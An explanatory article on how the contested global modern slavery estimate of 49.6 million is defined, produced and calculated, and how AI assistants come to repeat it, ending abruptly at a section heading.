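# How AI systems should report contested advocacy statistics: the case of modern slavery and trafficking figures

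## What the figures count, who produces them, and why AI systems meet the problem

Modern slavery is an umbrella term for exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence, deception or abuse of power. An AI assistant asked "How many people are in modern slavery?" will usually answer "about 50 million". This rounds up the estimate in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022) that 49.6 million people, or nearly one in every 150, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Three organisations jointly published the report in September 2022: the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour; Walk Free, a human rights group that campaigns against slavery; and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency.

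The 49.6 million is a prevalence estimate, a calculated figure for how many people are in a given condition, rather than a count of identified cases such as the victims known to a police force or a shelter. Researchers reached it with household surveys, case records and statistical models, and other researchers dispute how far to trust it. The short answer leaves out all of this, along with what the number covers and who produced it.

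### Two conditions under one name

The Global Estimates add together 27.6 million people in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage.

The producers base their definition of forced labour on a 1930 ILO convention, which covers all work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person did not offer to do voluntarily. Work must be both coerced and involuntary to qualify, so being miserable or badly paid is not enough. But coercion includes more than most readers would expect from the word "slavery". ILO, Walk Free and IOM found that the most common form was withheld wages, which 36 per cent of those affected had experienced, followed by threats of dismissal, at about one in five. Confinement and physical violence were less common. Of the 27.6 million people in forced labour, 17.3 million were working for private employers outside the sex trade, 6.3 million were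 in commercial sexual exploitation, and 3.9 million were doing work imposed by a state. More than half of the state cases involved some abuse of compulsory prison labour.

Forced marriage is marriage without consent. The estimate counts only marriages that survey respondents described as forced, so it excludes arranged marriages to which both partners agreed. It also excludes many child marriages because the data are too limited for a global figure, although two UN committees regard child marriage as a form of forced marriage. ILO and Walk Free Foundation's *Methodology of the global estimates of modern slavery* (2017) reports that when researchers tested the survey for the previous edition, people in Ethiopia, Indonesia and Nigeria had trouble telling "arranged" from "forced". The researchers then added a separate question about consent.

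"Modern slavery" itself has no definition in law. Slavery does: a League of Nations convention of 1926 defined it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. The Global Estimates do not explicitly include slavery in that sense, so "50 million slaves" is a good deal stronger than the measurement behind it. (The producers are not always strict about this either. Their introduction speaks of 50 million people "in some form of slavery".)

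The phrase "on any given day" also means that the figure is a stock, the number of people in a condition at one moment. A flow is the number who were in it at any time during a period, and it can be far larger. In the 2017 edition, the stock was 40.3 million and the flow over the five years from 2012 to 2016 was 89 million. These are two ways of expressing the same estimate, so a person who quotes the 89 million is not citing a rival one.

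### Why it is not a count of trafficked people

Trafficking in persons has its own definition, in the UN's Palermo Protocol of 2000. It requires an act (recruiting, moving, harbouring or receiving someone), a means (force, fraud, coercion or the like) and the purpose of exploitation. The means is not required when the victim is under 18. For victims of any age, intent to exploit is enough, even if the exploitation never takes place.

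Trafficking therefore overlaps only partly with forced labour and forced marriage. Someone the police free on the way to a forced job has been trafficked but has not yet done any forced labour. A victim of trafficking for organ removal may never do any. Other people are in forced labour or a forced marriage without having been trafficked. The three organisations explain this in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025), the full methodology for their 2021 figures. They state that trafficking is "not explicitly measured" and that the extent of the overlap is still unknown. "50 million trafficked people" therefore misreports the figure, and nobody has a percentage that would convert it into a number of trafficking victims.

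The mistake is understandable, and the ILO's own changes of position help to explain it. ILO (2005), its first global estimate, estimated that at least 12.3 million people were in forced labour and classed at least 2.4 million of them, about a fifth, as victims of trafficking. ILO (2012) treated trafficking as something that "can also be regarded as forced labour" and presented its new total as covering all trafficking for labour and sexual exploitation. The ILO now says that the overlap between forced labour and trafficking is unknown, which is its third position in twenty years and probably the most defensible.

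Other sources use the two terms close together, which makes it easy to apply the modern slavery figure to trafficking by mistake. Walk Free's *Global findings* gives the 49.6 million figure on a website that elsewhere lists human trafficking as a type of modern slavery. *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby, 2026) correctly gives "around 50 million" as the figure for modern slavery, but the article covers both subjects and opens with the World Day Against Trafficking in Persons.

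### Seven headline figures since 1999

A headline figure is the number by which an estimate becomes known. The 49.6 million figure has several predecessors that are still easy to find. The oldest in common use is 27 million, which Kevin Bales, co-founder of the campaign group Free the Slaves, offered as an approximation in the 1999 book *Disposable People*. It remained the standard number for about 14 years, as The American Conservative's *Global Slavery Index* recounts.

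The ILO's 2005 estimate of 12.3 million was less than half as large, because it covered only forced labour and used a different method. Its researchers extrapolated from reported cases to unreported ones. A refined version of this method gave 20.9 million in 2012. The ILO warned at the time against reading the difference between its two figures as an increase, since both the method and the data had changed.

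Walk Free Foundation entered the field with its *Global Slavery Index 2013* (2013), which ranked 162 countries and put the world total at 29.8 million. Bales worked on the Index and switched to its figure. Its definition of slavery included forced marriage, debt bondage and the exploitation of children as well as forced labour. Bridget Anderson, a migration scholar at Oxford, objected that the Index grouped together "unjust situations" and labelled them slavery. The American Conservative complained that a total covering such different practices was of little use until it was broken down by type. The 2016 Index raised the total to 45.8 million, this time using random-sample surveys in 25 countries and extrapolating statistically to the rest.

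The ILO and Walk Free then began producing joint estimates, with the IOM as a partner. Their first, in 2017, was 40.3 million, 5.5 million lower than Walk Free's own figure from the year before. The drop does not mean that millions of people were freed in between. The joint estimates did address the practical complaint by reporting forced labour and forced marriage separately.

| Published | Producer | Headline figure | Forced labour | Forced marriage |
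|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kevin Bales | 27 million | one total for "slaves" | not separate |
| 2005 | ILO | at least 12.3 million | at least 12.3 million | not counted |
| 2012 | ILO | 20.9 million | 20.9 million | only where it led to forced labour |
| 2013 | Walk Free | 29.8 million | one total | included in total |
| 2016 | Walk Free | 45.8 million | one total | included in total |
| 2017 | ILO and Walk Free, with IOM | 40.3 million | 24.9 million | 15.4 million |
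| 2022 | ILO, Walk Free and IOM | 49.6 million | 27.6 million | 22 million |

Between 2012 and 2022, the headline estimate rose by 28.7 million. Forced marriage, which the ILO had mostly left out in 2012, accounted for 22 million of that increase. The forced labour estimate rose by the other 6.7 million, but the method behind it also changed, from reported cases to surveys.

Sources disagree about whether the last step, from 40.3 to 49.6 million, shows a real increase. ILO, Walk Free and IOM write that the situation "appears to be worsening". They maintain that the two totals are comparable despite improvements in method, but advise caution over the breakdowns. A scholar of modern slavery disagrees in The Conversation, comparing the later figure to the reading from a better bathroom scale, which tells people more about their weight but does not mean that they have gained any.

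The regional breakdowns give the sceptic some support. Forced marriage in Africa fell from 5.8 million in the 2017 edition to 3.2 million in the 2022 edition, while in Europe and Central Asia it rose from about 340,000 to 2.3 million. Real change on that scale in five years is hard to believe, because the producers themselves call forced marriage "a life sentence" in most cases. The total is the sum of the regional figures, so if those are not comparable between editions, it is unclear how the total could be. An assistant can safely report both totals with their dates, but it should attribute the claim that "modern slavery has risen by almost 10 million" to the producers.

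The 2022 edition still seems to be the latest. The September 2025 volume explains the methods behind the existing estimate and contains no new one, and Walk Free's website still gave 49.6 million in November 2026. Writers still use the figure in the present tense, as *Modern abolitionist movement needed to free the 50 million enslaved globally* (McKenzie, 2026) does. But it describes 2021, and the forced labour surveys behind it date from 2017 to 2020.

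### Two UN agencies and a campaign group

The ILO sets international labour standards, and governments, employers and trade unions all have a say in running it. The IOM works with migrants and assists victims of trafficking, so it holds case records. Walk Free, by contrast, is an advocacy body, in the sense that it campaigns on the problem it measures. The philanthropists Andrew and Nicola Forrest founded it (Walk Free Foundation, *The Global Slavery Index 2013*, 2013), and on its website it undertakes to "independently and unashamedly agitate for change".

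The ILO, Walk Free and the IOM all contributed to the substance of the joint work. They credit the methodology to four principal authors: a consultant to the ILO, two ILO staff members and Jacqueline Joudo Larsen of Walk Free. The same four carried out the statistical analysis with two people from the IOM. The polling company Gallup ran the interviews. The United States Department of Labor and the French government provided part of the funding through the ILO. The terms of use require anyone who reuses the material to credit all three organisations, though news reports often call them just "the UN".

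Walk Free also publishes the Global Slavery Index in its own name. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* explains that the Global Estimates cover the world and its regions, while the Index covers individual countries. For the world total, the Index pages repeat the joint figure of 49.6 million, so a person or program that finds the number in both places should not treat one as confirmation of the other.

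Whether a producer is an official body or an advocacy group is a poor guide to how far to trust its numbers here, even leaving aside the shared authorship, because official bodies can also have an advocate's purpose. The ILO, a UN agency, produced its 2005 estimate alone, and in 2012 it wrote that the figure had "served its main purpose", which was to raise awareness of forced labour and stimulate action against it. Minderoo, the Forrests' philanthropic foundation, used similar language when it announced a research award for Walk Free, describing the statistics as "powerful tools for changemakers".

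Conduct on the research side is just as mixed. Walk Free commissioned an independent review of the 2017 method, and the partners drew on its suggestions for the next edition. An organisation that campaigns against slavery may well have a motive to prefer a large number, which is a good reason to examine closely how it got the number but is not evidence that the number is too large. Publishing a survey under the UN emblem does not make it more accurate either.

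### How an assistant comes by a number

A large language model, the kind of program behind an AI assistant, can obtain a figure through training or retrieval. In training, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which words follow which, so a phrase that recurs often enough, such as "50 million people in modern slavery", becomes a likely continuation. The training text stops at some date and will also contain the 27 million, the 40.3 million and the other figures, often without a year attached. The model does not normally keep a record of which document a number came from. In retrieval, software searches the web or a database and gives the model some documents to use in its answer. Retrieval can supply a date and a source, but the answer then depends on what the search returned, which might be the methodology volume, a campaign page or a magazine article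 from 2013.

Any answer involves choosing a figure, a source to credit and a level of confidence, even if nobody thinks of these as choices. The figure could be 49.6 million for modern slavery as a whole, or 27.6 million if the user was asking about forced labour. The answer could credit the UN, the ILO, Walk Free, all three partners (the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM) or nobody. "There are 50 million people in modern slavery" and "the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM estimated that 49.6 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage on any given day in 2021" draw on the same research, but only the second gives the user enough information to check the claim.

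## How the estimate of 49.6 million is calculated

No single source covers every kind of modern slavery, so ILO, Walk Free and IOM calculated the total in parts. They used household surveys for some parts, records of assisted trafficking victims for others, and published documents for forced labour imposed by states. Their 2022 report summarised the method in a short annex. They published the weights and model coefficients three years later, in a methodology volume.

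| Part of the total (millions of people) | Adults | Children | Together | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour for private employers, outside the sex trade | 16.0 | 1.3 | 17.3 | Surveys for adults, a ratio from victim records for children |
| Commercial sexual exploitation | 4.6 | 1.7 | 6.3 | Ratios from victim records |
| Forced labour imposed by a state | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 | Documented cases |
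| Forced marriage | 13.0 | 9.0 | 22.0 | Surveys |
| Total | 37.3 | 12.3 | 49.6 | |

About a third of the total is the estimated 16.0 million adults in forced labour for private employers outside the sex trade. The producers multiplied that figure by various ratios to estimate the number of people of all ages in commercial sexual exploitation and of all children in forced labour for private employers, which added another 7.6 million people. An error in the 16.0 million figure therefore affects nearly half of the total.

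### Surveying adults about forced labour

Gallup ran the forced labour surveys in 68 countries between 2017 and 2020, as an extra set of questions in its World Poll, a yearly international survey. It usually interviewed 1,000 to 1,200 people per country, and 2,000 or more in a few, such as Indonesia and Russia. In each country, it typically selected 100 to 150 small areas and sent interviewers along random routes to find households. The interviewers used a table of random numbers to pick one person aged 15 or over in each household. They interviewed people face to face until the pandemic and by telephone in 2020.

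The 77,914 respondents answered for themselves and for their living parents, siblings, children, and spouse or partner. This brought the sample to 628,598 people including the respondents, or about eight per interview. The producers asked about relatives because forced labour is so rare that only about 15 people in a survey of 1,000 report it for themselves. Relatives may also live abroad, so the answers can cover migrant workers whom interviewers in their home country could not have met.

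Interviewers went through twelve situations and asked whether the respondent or a relative had ever had to work in that way against their will, rather than asking whether anyone was in "forced labour". The situations included dangerous conditions, very low or no wages, work to pay off a debt, and little or no freedom to change employer. One item was work "for a master or as a slave". If the answer was yes, the interviewer asked who it had happened to, when it last happened, how long it lasted, in which country and in what kind of work. The interviewer also asked what had kept the person from quitting, and wrote down the reply in the respondent's own words.

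A person counted as an adult in forced labour only if all five of these conditions held:

1. The person was at least 18 at the time of the survey.
2. The respondent answered yes to at least one of the twelve questions about unwilling work, or refused to answer.
3. The respondent described a penalty or threat that kept the person in the work, or refused to say.
4. The work was neither commercial sex nor military.
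5. The latest episode fell within the past five years.

The third condition required the most judgement, because coders had to turn free-text replies into a yes or a no. Two coders read the replies independently and discussed any disagreement, and a third person decided if they could not agree. The coders did not count poverty as a penalty, or overtime without any threat, or late wages unless the respondent described the delay as a means of coercion. But they did count replies that the employer would fire the worker, which they took as a threat of dismissal that exploited the worker's vulnerability.

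That last choice is debatable, since many people in ordinary bad jobs stay because they fear losing them. The second condition makes it less likely that such people are counted, because the respondent must already have described the work as against the person's will. The coders also filed any reply that implied verbal, psychological or economic abuse under "threats of violence", which the producers say is why the category has so many cases. Published percentages for threats of violence therefore cover much more than threats to hurt someone.

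The estimate counts refusals to answer as cases, but not answers of "don't know". The producers reason that a person who refuses may be hiding an experience, perhaps for fear of the employer, whereas a person who does not know lacks the information. On each of the twelve questions about unwilling work, 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of people refused and between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent did not know. The rates rose to about 6 per cent and nearly 19 per cent on the question about what kept the person from leaving, which interviewers asked only people who had already reported unwilling work. The rule excludes about three times as many unclear answers to that question as it counts, so it does not seem designed to inflate the figure.

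It is less clear how a refusal at the earlier stage could satisfy all five conditions, because the interviewer then skipped the questions about age and timing. Such refusals may have made little difference. They would presumably leave no record of the person's relationship to the respondent, and that record is missing for only seven of the 2,990 adults the surveys identified in forced labour over the five years.

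Respondents placed 2,276 of the 2,990 cases in the past year and only 714 in the four years before that. Some imbalance is to be expected because the question was about the latest episode, but the producers also see it as a sign of substantial memory failure. They discuss multiplying the past year's cases by five, which would have given 11,380 cases instead of 2,990, but they did not do so. People tend to remember old events as more recent than they were, so some of the past year's cases probably belong to earlier years. Multiplying would also have counted a person who spent all five years in forced labour five times.

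### From five years to a single day

A question about a single day would find too few cases, which is why the interviews cover five years. The answers therefore yield a flow, while the headline figure is a stock, so the producers had to convert one into the other. They explain the conversion with an invented population of 12 people, whom an imaginary researcher observes at five points in time. Seven of them are never in forced labour. The other five have these histories:

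| Person | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Times in forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| No. 7 | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| No. 8 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| No. 11 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| No. 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Number in forced labour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

Five people were in forced labour at some time, so the flow is 5. At each point exactly three people were in it, so the stock is 3. The link between the two is duration. The five people spent an average of (2 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 points in forced labour, which is 3 out of 5, or 0.6 of the period:

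stock = flow × average share of the period spent in forced labour

3 = 5 × 0.6

A person who spent the whole five-year period in forced labour adds one to the stock, and a person who spent six months in it adds a tenth. Adults spent an average of 15.4 months in forced labour, or about 0.26 of the 60 months, according to the 2022 report by ILO, Walk Free and IOM. A stock of 16.0 million therefore implies a flow of roughly 62 million adults over the five years.

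The converted figure is sensitive to how long each case lasted, which respondents had to recall for themselves and often guess for their relatives. If the true average were 12 months, the same flow of 62 million would give a stock of about 12.5 million.

### Weighing self-reports against reports on relatives

Respondents reported forced labour much more often for themselves than for their families. The rate over five years was 15.6 per thousand for respondents themselves, 8.0 for spouses and partners, 3.9 for parents, 3.1 for siblings and 1.6 for children. Gallup chose its respondents at random, so they should not be five times as likely to fall into forced labour as their own brothers and sisters. Either people exaggerate their own experience or they fail to report their relatives' experience, because they do not know of it or do not want to mention it. Both may be true. (Part of the gap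 is also an artefact. These rates divide the adult cases by relatives of all ages, and a ten-year-old cannot be an adult case.)

If the producers had simply pooled everyone, the low rates for relatives would have swamped the self-reports and given an overall rate of 4.8 per thousand. Instead they weighted the answers so that the result is an average of two estimates:

combined estimate = α × (estimate from self-reports) + (1 − α) × (estimate from reports on relatives)

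Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the self-reports count. Suppose self-reports overshoot the truth by some amount and reports on relatives fall short of it by another. The two errors cancel if

α × (overshoot of self-reports) = (1 − α) × (shortfall of reports on relatives)

If self-reports are exactly right, the overshoot is zero and α should be 1, which means ignoring what people report about relatives. If the two errors are equally large, α should be 0.5. Nobody knows the size of either error. The producers argued that self-reports should get more weight, which puts α somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and took the midpoint, 0.75.

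The raw rates give an idea of how much this matters. The rate for all relatives together is about 3.2 per thousand.

| Weight on self-reports (α) | Calculation | Rate per thousand over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 15.6 + 0.5 × 3.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.75 (the producers' choice) | 0.75 × 15.6 + 0.25 × 3.2 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1 × 15.6 | 15.6 |

This only illustrates the method. The real calculation also adjusts for each country's population, the make-up of the sample and family size, since a person with many relatives can enter the survey through any of them. Still, the flow of 62 million is about 11.5 per thousand of the world's adults, so the raw rates are not far off. Moving α to either end of the range would change the rate by about a quarter.

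Using the midpoint is a convention, and the range itself is also open to argument. Starting it at 0.5 assumes that people understate their relatives' experience by at least as much as they exaggerate their own. If they exaggerated more than they understated, the right α would be below 0.5 and the estimate would fall further. There is no particular evidence for that, and people plausibly know little about a brother's working conditions in another country. A survey that asked people only about themselves would be equivalent to α = 1 and would have produced a larger estimate than the published one. The value of 0.75 seems a reasonable guess, but the choice changes the total by millions of people. The 2022 annex mentions that self-reports carry more weight without stating how much more.

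### Predicting the countries without a survey

The world total covers 189 countries and territories, of which 68 had usable forced labour surveys. Joudo Larsen and David (2017) explain in *Global Estimates Methodology* that, for the previous edition, the producers treated their 48 surveyed countries as a sample of the world and weighted them up to the global population. But those countries had not been chosen at random. For the 2022 edition, the producers stopped treating the surveyed countries as a sample of the world and used a statistical model to estimate values for the other 121, a method called imputation.

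The model is a weighted linear regression. For each country j it relates the rate of adult forced labour to a few known characteristics:

yⱼ = xⱼβ + eⱼ

In this equation, yⱼ is the rate of forced labour among adults in country j, and xⱼ is a list of facts about the country, namely its region and its international migrant workers. The coefficients in β set how much each fact raises or lowers the rate, and eⱼ is whatever the model fails to explain. The producers estimated β from the surveyed countries by choosing the values that make the squared errors as small as possible, with each country weighted by its adult population, wⱼ. They then added up the world:

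world total = sum of wⱼyⱼ over the surveyed countries + sum of wⱼxⱼβ over all the others

They multiplied the adult population by the surveyed rate where a survey exists, and by the predicted rate elsewhere.

The producers tried 22 versions of the model with different combinations of region, migrant workers and national income, and chose between them using a standard score for how well a model is likely to predict new data. They dropped income because it was not always statistically significant. They suggest this is because the surveys reach people in the country where they live now, while forced labour may have more to do with the wealth of the country where the exploitation took place.

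The producers had no survey data for China, so they imputed its rate. The ILO puts China in Eastern Asia, where only Mongolia and South Korea had surveys, so the regional part of China's predicted rate comes from 2,075 interviews in those two countries. South Korea's data count far more than Mongolia's because the model gives more weight to larger populations. The model then uses the migrant worker variable to adjust the prediction for China. Northern America had no surveys either, so the producers gave the United States and Canada the regional value for northern, southern and western Europe. These predictions may be good enough for a world total, where some errors cancel out, but nobody should quote them as findings about China or the United States.

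The regional figures for forced labour need one more adjustment, because the surveys record where people live, whereas the published totals refer to where the exploitation happened. If a woman in Indonesia reports that an employer forced her into domestic work in Oman, her case counts towards the total for the Arab States. The producers used the surveys to estimate what share of each region's cases took place in each other region, and reassigned the cases in those proportions. This leaves the world total unchanged.

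### Sexual exploitation as a multiple of other forced labour

The surveys found too few cases of forced commercial sexual exploitation to support an estimate. People are reluctant to report it to a household interviewer, and for ethical reasons interviewers did not question anyone under 15. The producers therefore worked out how common it is relative to other forced labour and applied that ratio to the survey figure for adults.

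The ratio comes from the Counter-Trafficking Data Collaborative, a database in which IOM and partner organisations pool anonymised records of trafficking victims they have assisted. It held 156,330 records, of which 42,613 fell within the right years and had the necessary details. The final model used only the 9,439 of these that came from IOM and two partners, A21 and RecollectiV.

They expressed the ratio as the odds p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of a group in sexual exploitation and 1 − p is the share in other forced labour. (The producers call these numbers "odds ratios", but they are plain odds.) A logit model predicts the logarithm of the odds for each group. For a girl, the logarithm is 0.2025. For a boy, the model adds 0.1040 to the girl's value, and for a woman it subtracts 0.4658. For a man, it makes both adjustments and subtracts a further 2.8531.

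For women this gives 0.2025 − 0.4658 = −0.2633. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.7685, or about 77 women in sexual exploitation for every 100 in other forced labour. The surveys and imputation had put the number of women in other forced labour at 5,361,000, so the estimate is

5,361,000 × 0.7685 ≈ 4,120,000 women in forced commercial sexual exploitation

For men the odds are 0.0492, about 5 for every 100. Multiplied by 10,656,000 men in other forced labour, this gives 524,000.

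The calculation relies on a strong assumption that the women in the database divide between sexual exploitation and other forced labour in the same proportion as all such women in the world. But the database contains only people who were found and helped. The odds are too high if police and charities look harder for victims in brothels than on farms or in private homes, and too low if victims of sexual exploitation are harder to reach. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which is the case.

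Differences in duration may also bias the estimate. The database lists people assisted over several years, which is closer to a flow, while the 5,361,000 is a stock. If sexual exploitation tends to be shorter than other forced labour, multiplying the stock by these odds overestimates the number of people in sexual exploitation. The producers did not correct for this because they wanted to keep the model simple and consistent with the 2017 edition.

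They also applied the same odds in every region. They had tried varying the odds by region, but the data had only about 50 labour cases from Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of the Northern American records concerned a single country. Using the same odds everywhere was perhaps the best they could do with such records, but as a result, regional differences in the published figures for sexual exploitation mostly reflect regional differences in other forced labour. *Improving the estimate of trafficking in human beings and modern slavery* (2024) presents a revised global estimate that combines the data from the ILO, Walk Free and the IOM with data from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

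### Children, at one or two removes

Children in forced labour pose a similar problem, because the surveys found too few of them for a reliable estimate. The producers used the same database to calculate the odds that a person in forced labour outside the sex trade is a child rather than an adult. The odds were 0.1233 for females and 0.0607 for males. They multiplied these by the adult figures to get 661,000 girls and 647,000 boys.

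To estimate children in commercial sexual exploitation, they multiplied again, this time by the odds of sexual exploitation for children. No evidence of coercion is necessary for this group, because the ILO treats all commercial sexual exploitation of children as forced labour. For girls the whole chain is

5,361,000 women × 0.1233 × 1.2244 ≈ 809,000 girls

| Group | Estimate in other forced labour | Odds of sexual exploitation | Estimate in sexual exploitation |
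|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,361,000 | 0.7685 | 4,120,000 |
| Men | 10,656,000 | 0.0492 | 524,000 |
| Girls | 661,000 | 1.2244 | 809,000 |
| Boys | 647,000 | 1.3587 | 879,000 |

Each woman in the survey-based adult estimate adds slightly more than one further person to the total, as a woman in sexual exploitation, a girl in other forced labour or a girl in sexual exploitation, while each man adds only about a fifth of a person. A mistake in the split between men and women would therefore change the total even if the 16.0 million were correct.

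The table also shows more boys than girls in commercial sexual exploitation, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The higher odds for boys come from the model's coefficient of 0.1040 for males, which is smaller than its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.1208. The true effect could easily be zero or in the opposite direction.

The volume misprints the ratio of girls to women in forced labour. One sentence gives about 123 girls for every 100 women, but with odds of 0.1233 the number should be about 12. The producers used the correct value in their calculation. A person or AI assistant relying on that sentence without the table beside it would overstate the ratio tenfold while citing the official source accurately.

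### Forced labour imposed by states

Household surveys miss people in prisons and barracks, so the producers used documents to estimate that 3.9 million people were in state-imposed forced labour. They began with the published comments of the ILO's Committee of Experts, a group of jurists who examine whether countries comply with the labour conventions they have ratified. In these comments, the committee identified laws and practices that breach the two conventions on forced labour. Researchers then searched reports by UN bodies, campaign groups, academics and the press to find out whether governments applied those laws, and to how many people.

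Researchers included a case if the sources had enough detail to classify the work and date it to between 2017 and 2021. They checked each source against at least one other where they could find one. They then used the number of people involved each year and the length of the work to estimate the stock, meaning the average number of people working at any one time. For example, a government that made 12,000 people work for one month a year would add about 1,000 to the total.

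Abuse of prison labour makes up 55 per cent of the cases of state-imposed forced labour. Another 27 per cent involve conscripts made to do non-military work, such as building roads, and 17 per cent involve compulsory work for economic development or work that goes beyond normal civic duties. The estimate leaves out children forcibly recruited by armies and militias, because its producers found no reliable figures for them.

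This component uses no survey weights or predictions for missing countries. Joudo Larsen and David described the corresponding figure in the 2017 edition, which came from 26 countries, as effectively a census of all cases. ILO, Walk Free and IOM now make a different assumption, that the cases they collected are representative of violations worldwide. Under either interpretation, undocumented practices add nothing to the figure, so it is probably more likely to be too low than too high.

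The producers also state that the method yields only a world figure, not representative regional estimates. Yet the regional forced labour figures in the 2022 report add up to the full 27.6 million, so the producers must have divided the state-imposed cases among regions in some way. This is another reason to treat the regional figures as less reliable than the world total.

### Forced marriage

Forced marriage is the largest component, at 22.0 million, and is estimated in largely the same way as adult forced labour. The surveys covered 109,204 respondents in 75 countries, or 931,394 people including their relatives. Seventy-one of the surveys were part of the Gallup World Poll. The other four were telephone surveys in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the producers added in 2021 because the previous edition had almost no information on the Gulf. Each reached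 about 2,000 Arabic-speaking adults but missed migrants who do not speak Arabic.

A marriage counted as a case if the respondent reported that someone had forced them or a relative to marry, and that the person who married had not consented. A refusal to answer either question again counted as a case, for the same reason. Refusals seem to matter more here than for forced labour, because 424 of the 3,218 cases (13 per cent) have no identified family member, and most of these are probably refusals.

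The person must also have been living in the forced marriage during the five-year period, but the volume describes this condition inconsistently. The text includes everyone still in a forced marriage, however long ago they married. The formula in the accompanying table subtracts the person's age at marriage from their present age and accepts only a difference of five years or less. That would exclude a woman whose family forced her to marry 20 years ago and who is still in the marriage.

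If the producers applied the formula as printed, the 22.0 million covers only recent marriages and leaves out most people who have lived in a forced marriage for longer, whereas it covers everyone if they followed the text. The survey rates weakly favour the formula, because respondents reported forced marriage less often for their parents (1.6 per thousand) than for their siblings (2.7), although forced marriage was hardly rarer when the parents married. But people may simply be unwilling to describe their parents' marriage as forced. The producers present the figure as everyone living in a forced marriage, so an assistant has to report it that way, although the method may not count all of them.

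Respondents again reported a far higher rate of forced marriage for themselves, 12.1 per thousand, than for any group of relatives, and the producers again gave self-reports more weight. For countries without a survey, they used a simpler model with region as the only predictor. They assumed that a forced marriage lasts at least the full five years, so they counted each case as one person on any given day and did not convert a flow into a stock. This assumption is plausible for most forced marriages, but under it a marriage that began a month before the interview, or one that ended early, counts as if it had lasted all five years.

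The final step adds the 22.0 million people in forced marriage to the 27.6 million in forced labour. The 2022 report acknowledges that one person can be in both conditions, but its producers describe no deduction for the overlap. A woman in a forced marriage who also works for an employer under threat therefore counts twice, so the number of separate people must be somewhat lower than the sum.

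## How much error the global estimate carries

In the last chapter of the 2025 methodology volume, ILO, Walk Free and IOM assess their own results more frankly than in the 2022 report. They do not want readers to treat the estimates as "hard figures", because the models that fill in missing countries have their own errors. They also concede "a low degree of replicability", so repeating the whole exercise might well produce a noticeably different number. The size of that difference is harder to establish, because the error range they publish covers only a small part of what could be wrong.

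### Gaps in the survey coverage

The 68 countries with usable forced labour surveys contain 37.4 per cent of the world's population. Coverage was about 57 per cent in each of Africa, the Americas, and Europe and Central Asia, but 34 per cent in the Arab States and only 22.5 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. Three large countries account for most of the Asian gap. China had no survey. Gallup surveyed India and Pakistan, but the producers discarded the results as too fragile, most likely because the pandemic had restricted the fieldwork. In *How can we estimate modern slavery globally?* (2023), the statisticians Seymour and Silverman advise care with any extrapolation to India and China, which hold a third of the world's population and have political and social features that other countries do not necessarily share.

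The 68 surveyed countries had an average of about 105,400 adults each in forced labour outside the sex trade, or about 7.2 million in total. A model therefore predicted the remaining 8.8 million of the 16.0 million, or 55 per cent.

The producers also give a much higher coverage figure of 95.6 per cent, which is the share of the world's population living in the 129 countries where respondents said the exploitation had taken place. This offers little reassurance, because one respondent's report is enough to put a country on the list. China must be on it, since coverage for Asia and the Pacific could not otherwise reach 98.4 per cent. But reports from a few migrants who worked in China and went home are very weak evidence of the rate among the people who live there.

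The 75 countries surveyed about forced marriage contain 56.5 per cent of the world's population. The producers apparently used Indian data for this estimate. It draws on only two more Asian countries than the forced labour estimate, yet coverage of the region's population is 55.5 per cent rather than 22.5 per cent. The difference is about 1.4 billion people, and only India and China are that large. The producers do not explain why they could use Indian respondents' answers about marriage but not their answers about work.

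### What the published interval leaves out

For adults in forced labour outside the sex trade, ILO, Walk Free and IOM give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15.6 to 16.4 million. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The range is very narrow for a hidden crime, and the three organisations warn that the low standard errors "may be giving a false sense of precision".

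To obtain the interval, they dropped one surveyed country at a time, let the model predict its value instead, and recalculated the world total. They put the standard error at 198,000. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times that number:

16,017,000 ± 1.96 × 198,000 = 15,629,000 to 16,405,000

This calculation includes only the uncertainty about which countries happened to have surveys, and treats every national survey result as exact. But if about 15 people in a survey of 1,000 report forced labour, chance could easily have made it 8 or 22. Pooling the surveys reduces this error without removing it. Across all 68 countries, 1,217 adults reported that they had been in forced labour themselves. Even in a perfect random sample, the standard error of such a count is about its square root, here 35, or 2.9 per cent. The published standard error for the whole estimate is only 1.2 per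 cent, so the sampling error it omits is probably larger than the error it includes.

The interval also depends on the model's errors averaging out to zero and on people's answers being right, and neither is safe to assume. The producers' decision to give self-reports 75 per cent of the weight could alone shift the estimate by about a quarter, or 4 million people, ten times their published margin of error.

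In their analysis of the pandemic, the producers estimated 19.0 million adults in forced labour from the pre-pandemic face-to-face surveys alone, and 10.8 million from the later telephone surveys alone. Both numbers are well outside the interval. The two sets of surveys covered different countries, and people may answer differently on the telephone, so the 43 per cent drop does not measure the effect of the pandemic. The published figure in effect combines these two estimates, which are about 8 million apart.

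The drop is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 report, in which ILO, Walk Free and IOM wrote that they had probably understated the growth of forced labour because their data only partly reflected the pandemic. In the later surveys, 239 people had left forced labour in 2020, and 77 of them gave the pandemic as the main reason. The pandemic seems to have pushed some people into forced labour and ended it for others, and the surveys cannot show which effect was larger.

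### Leaving one country out

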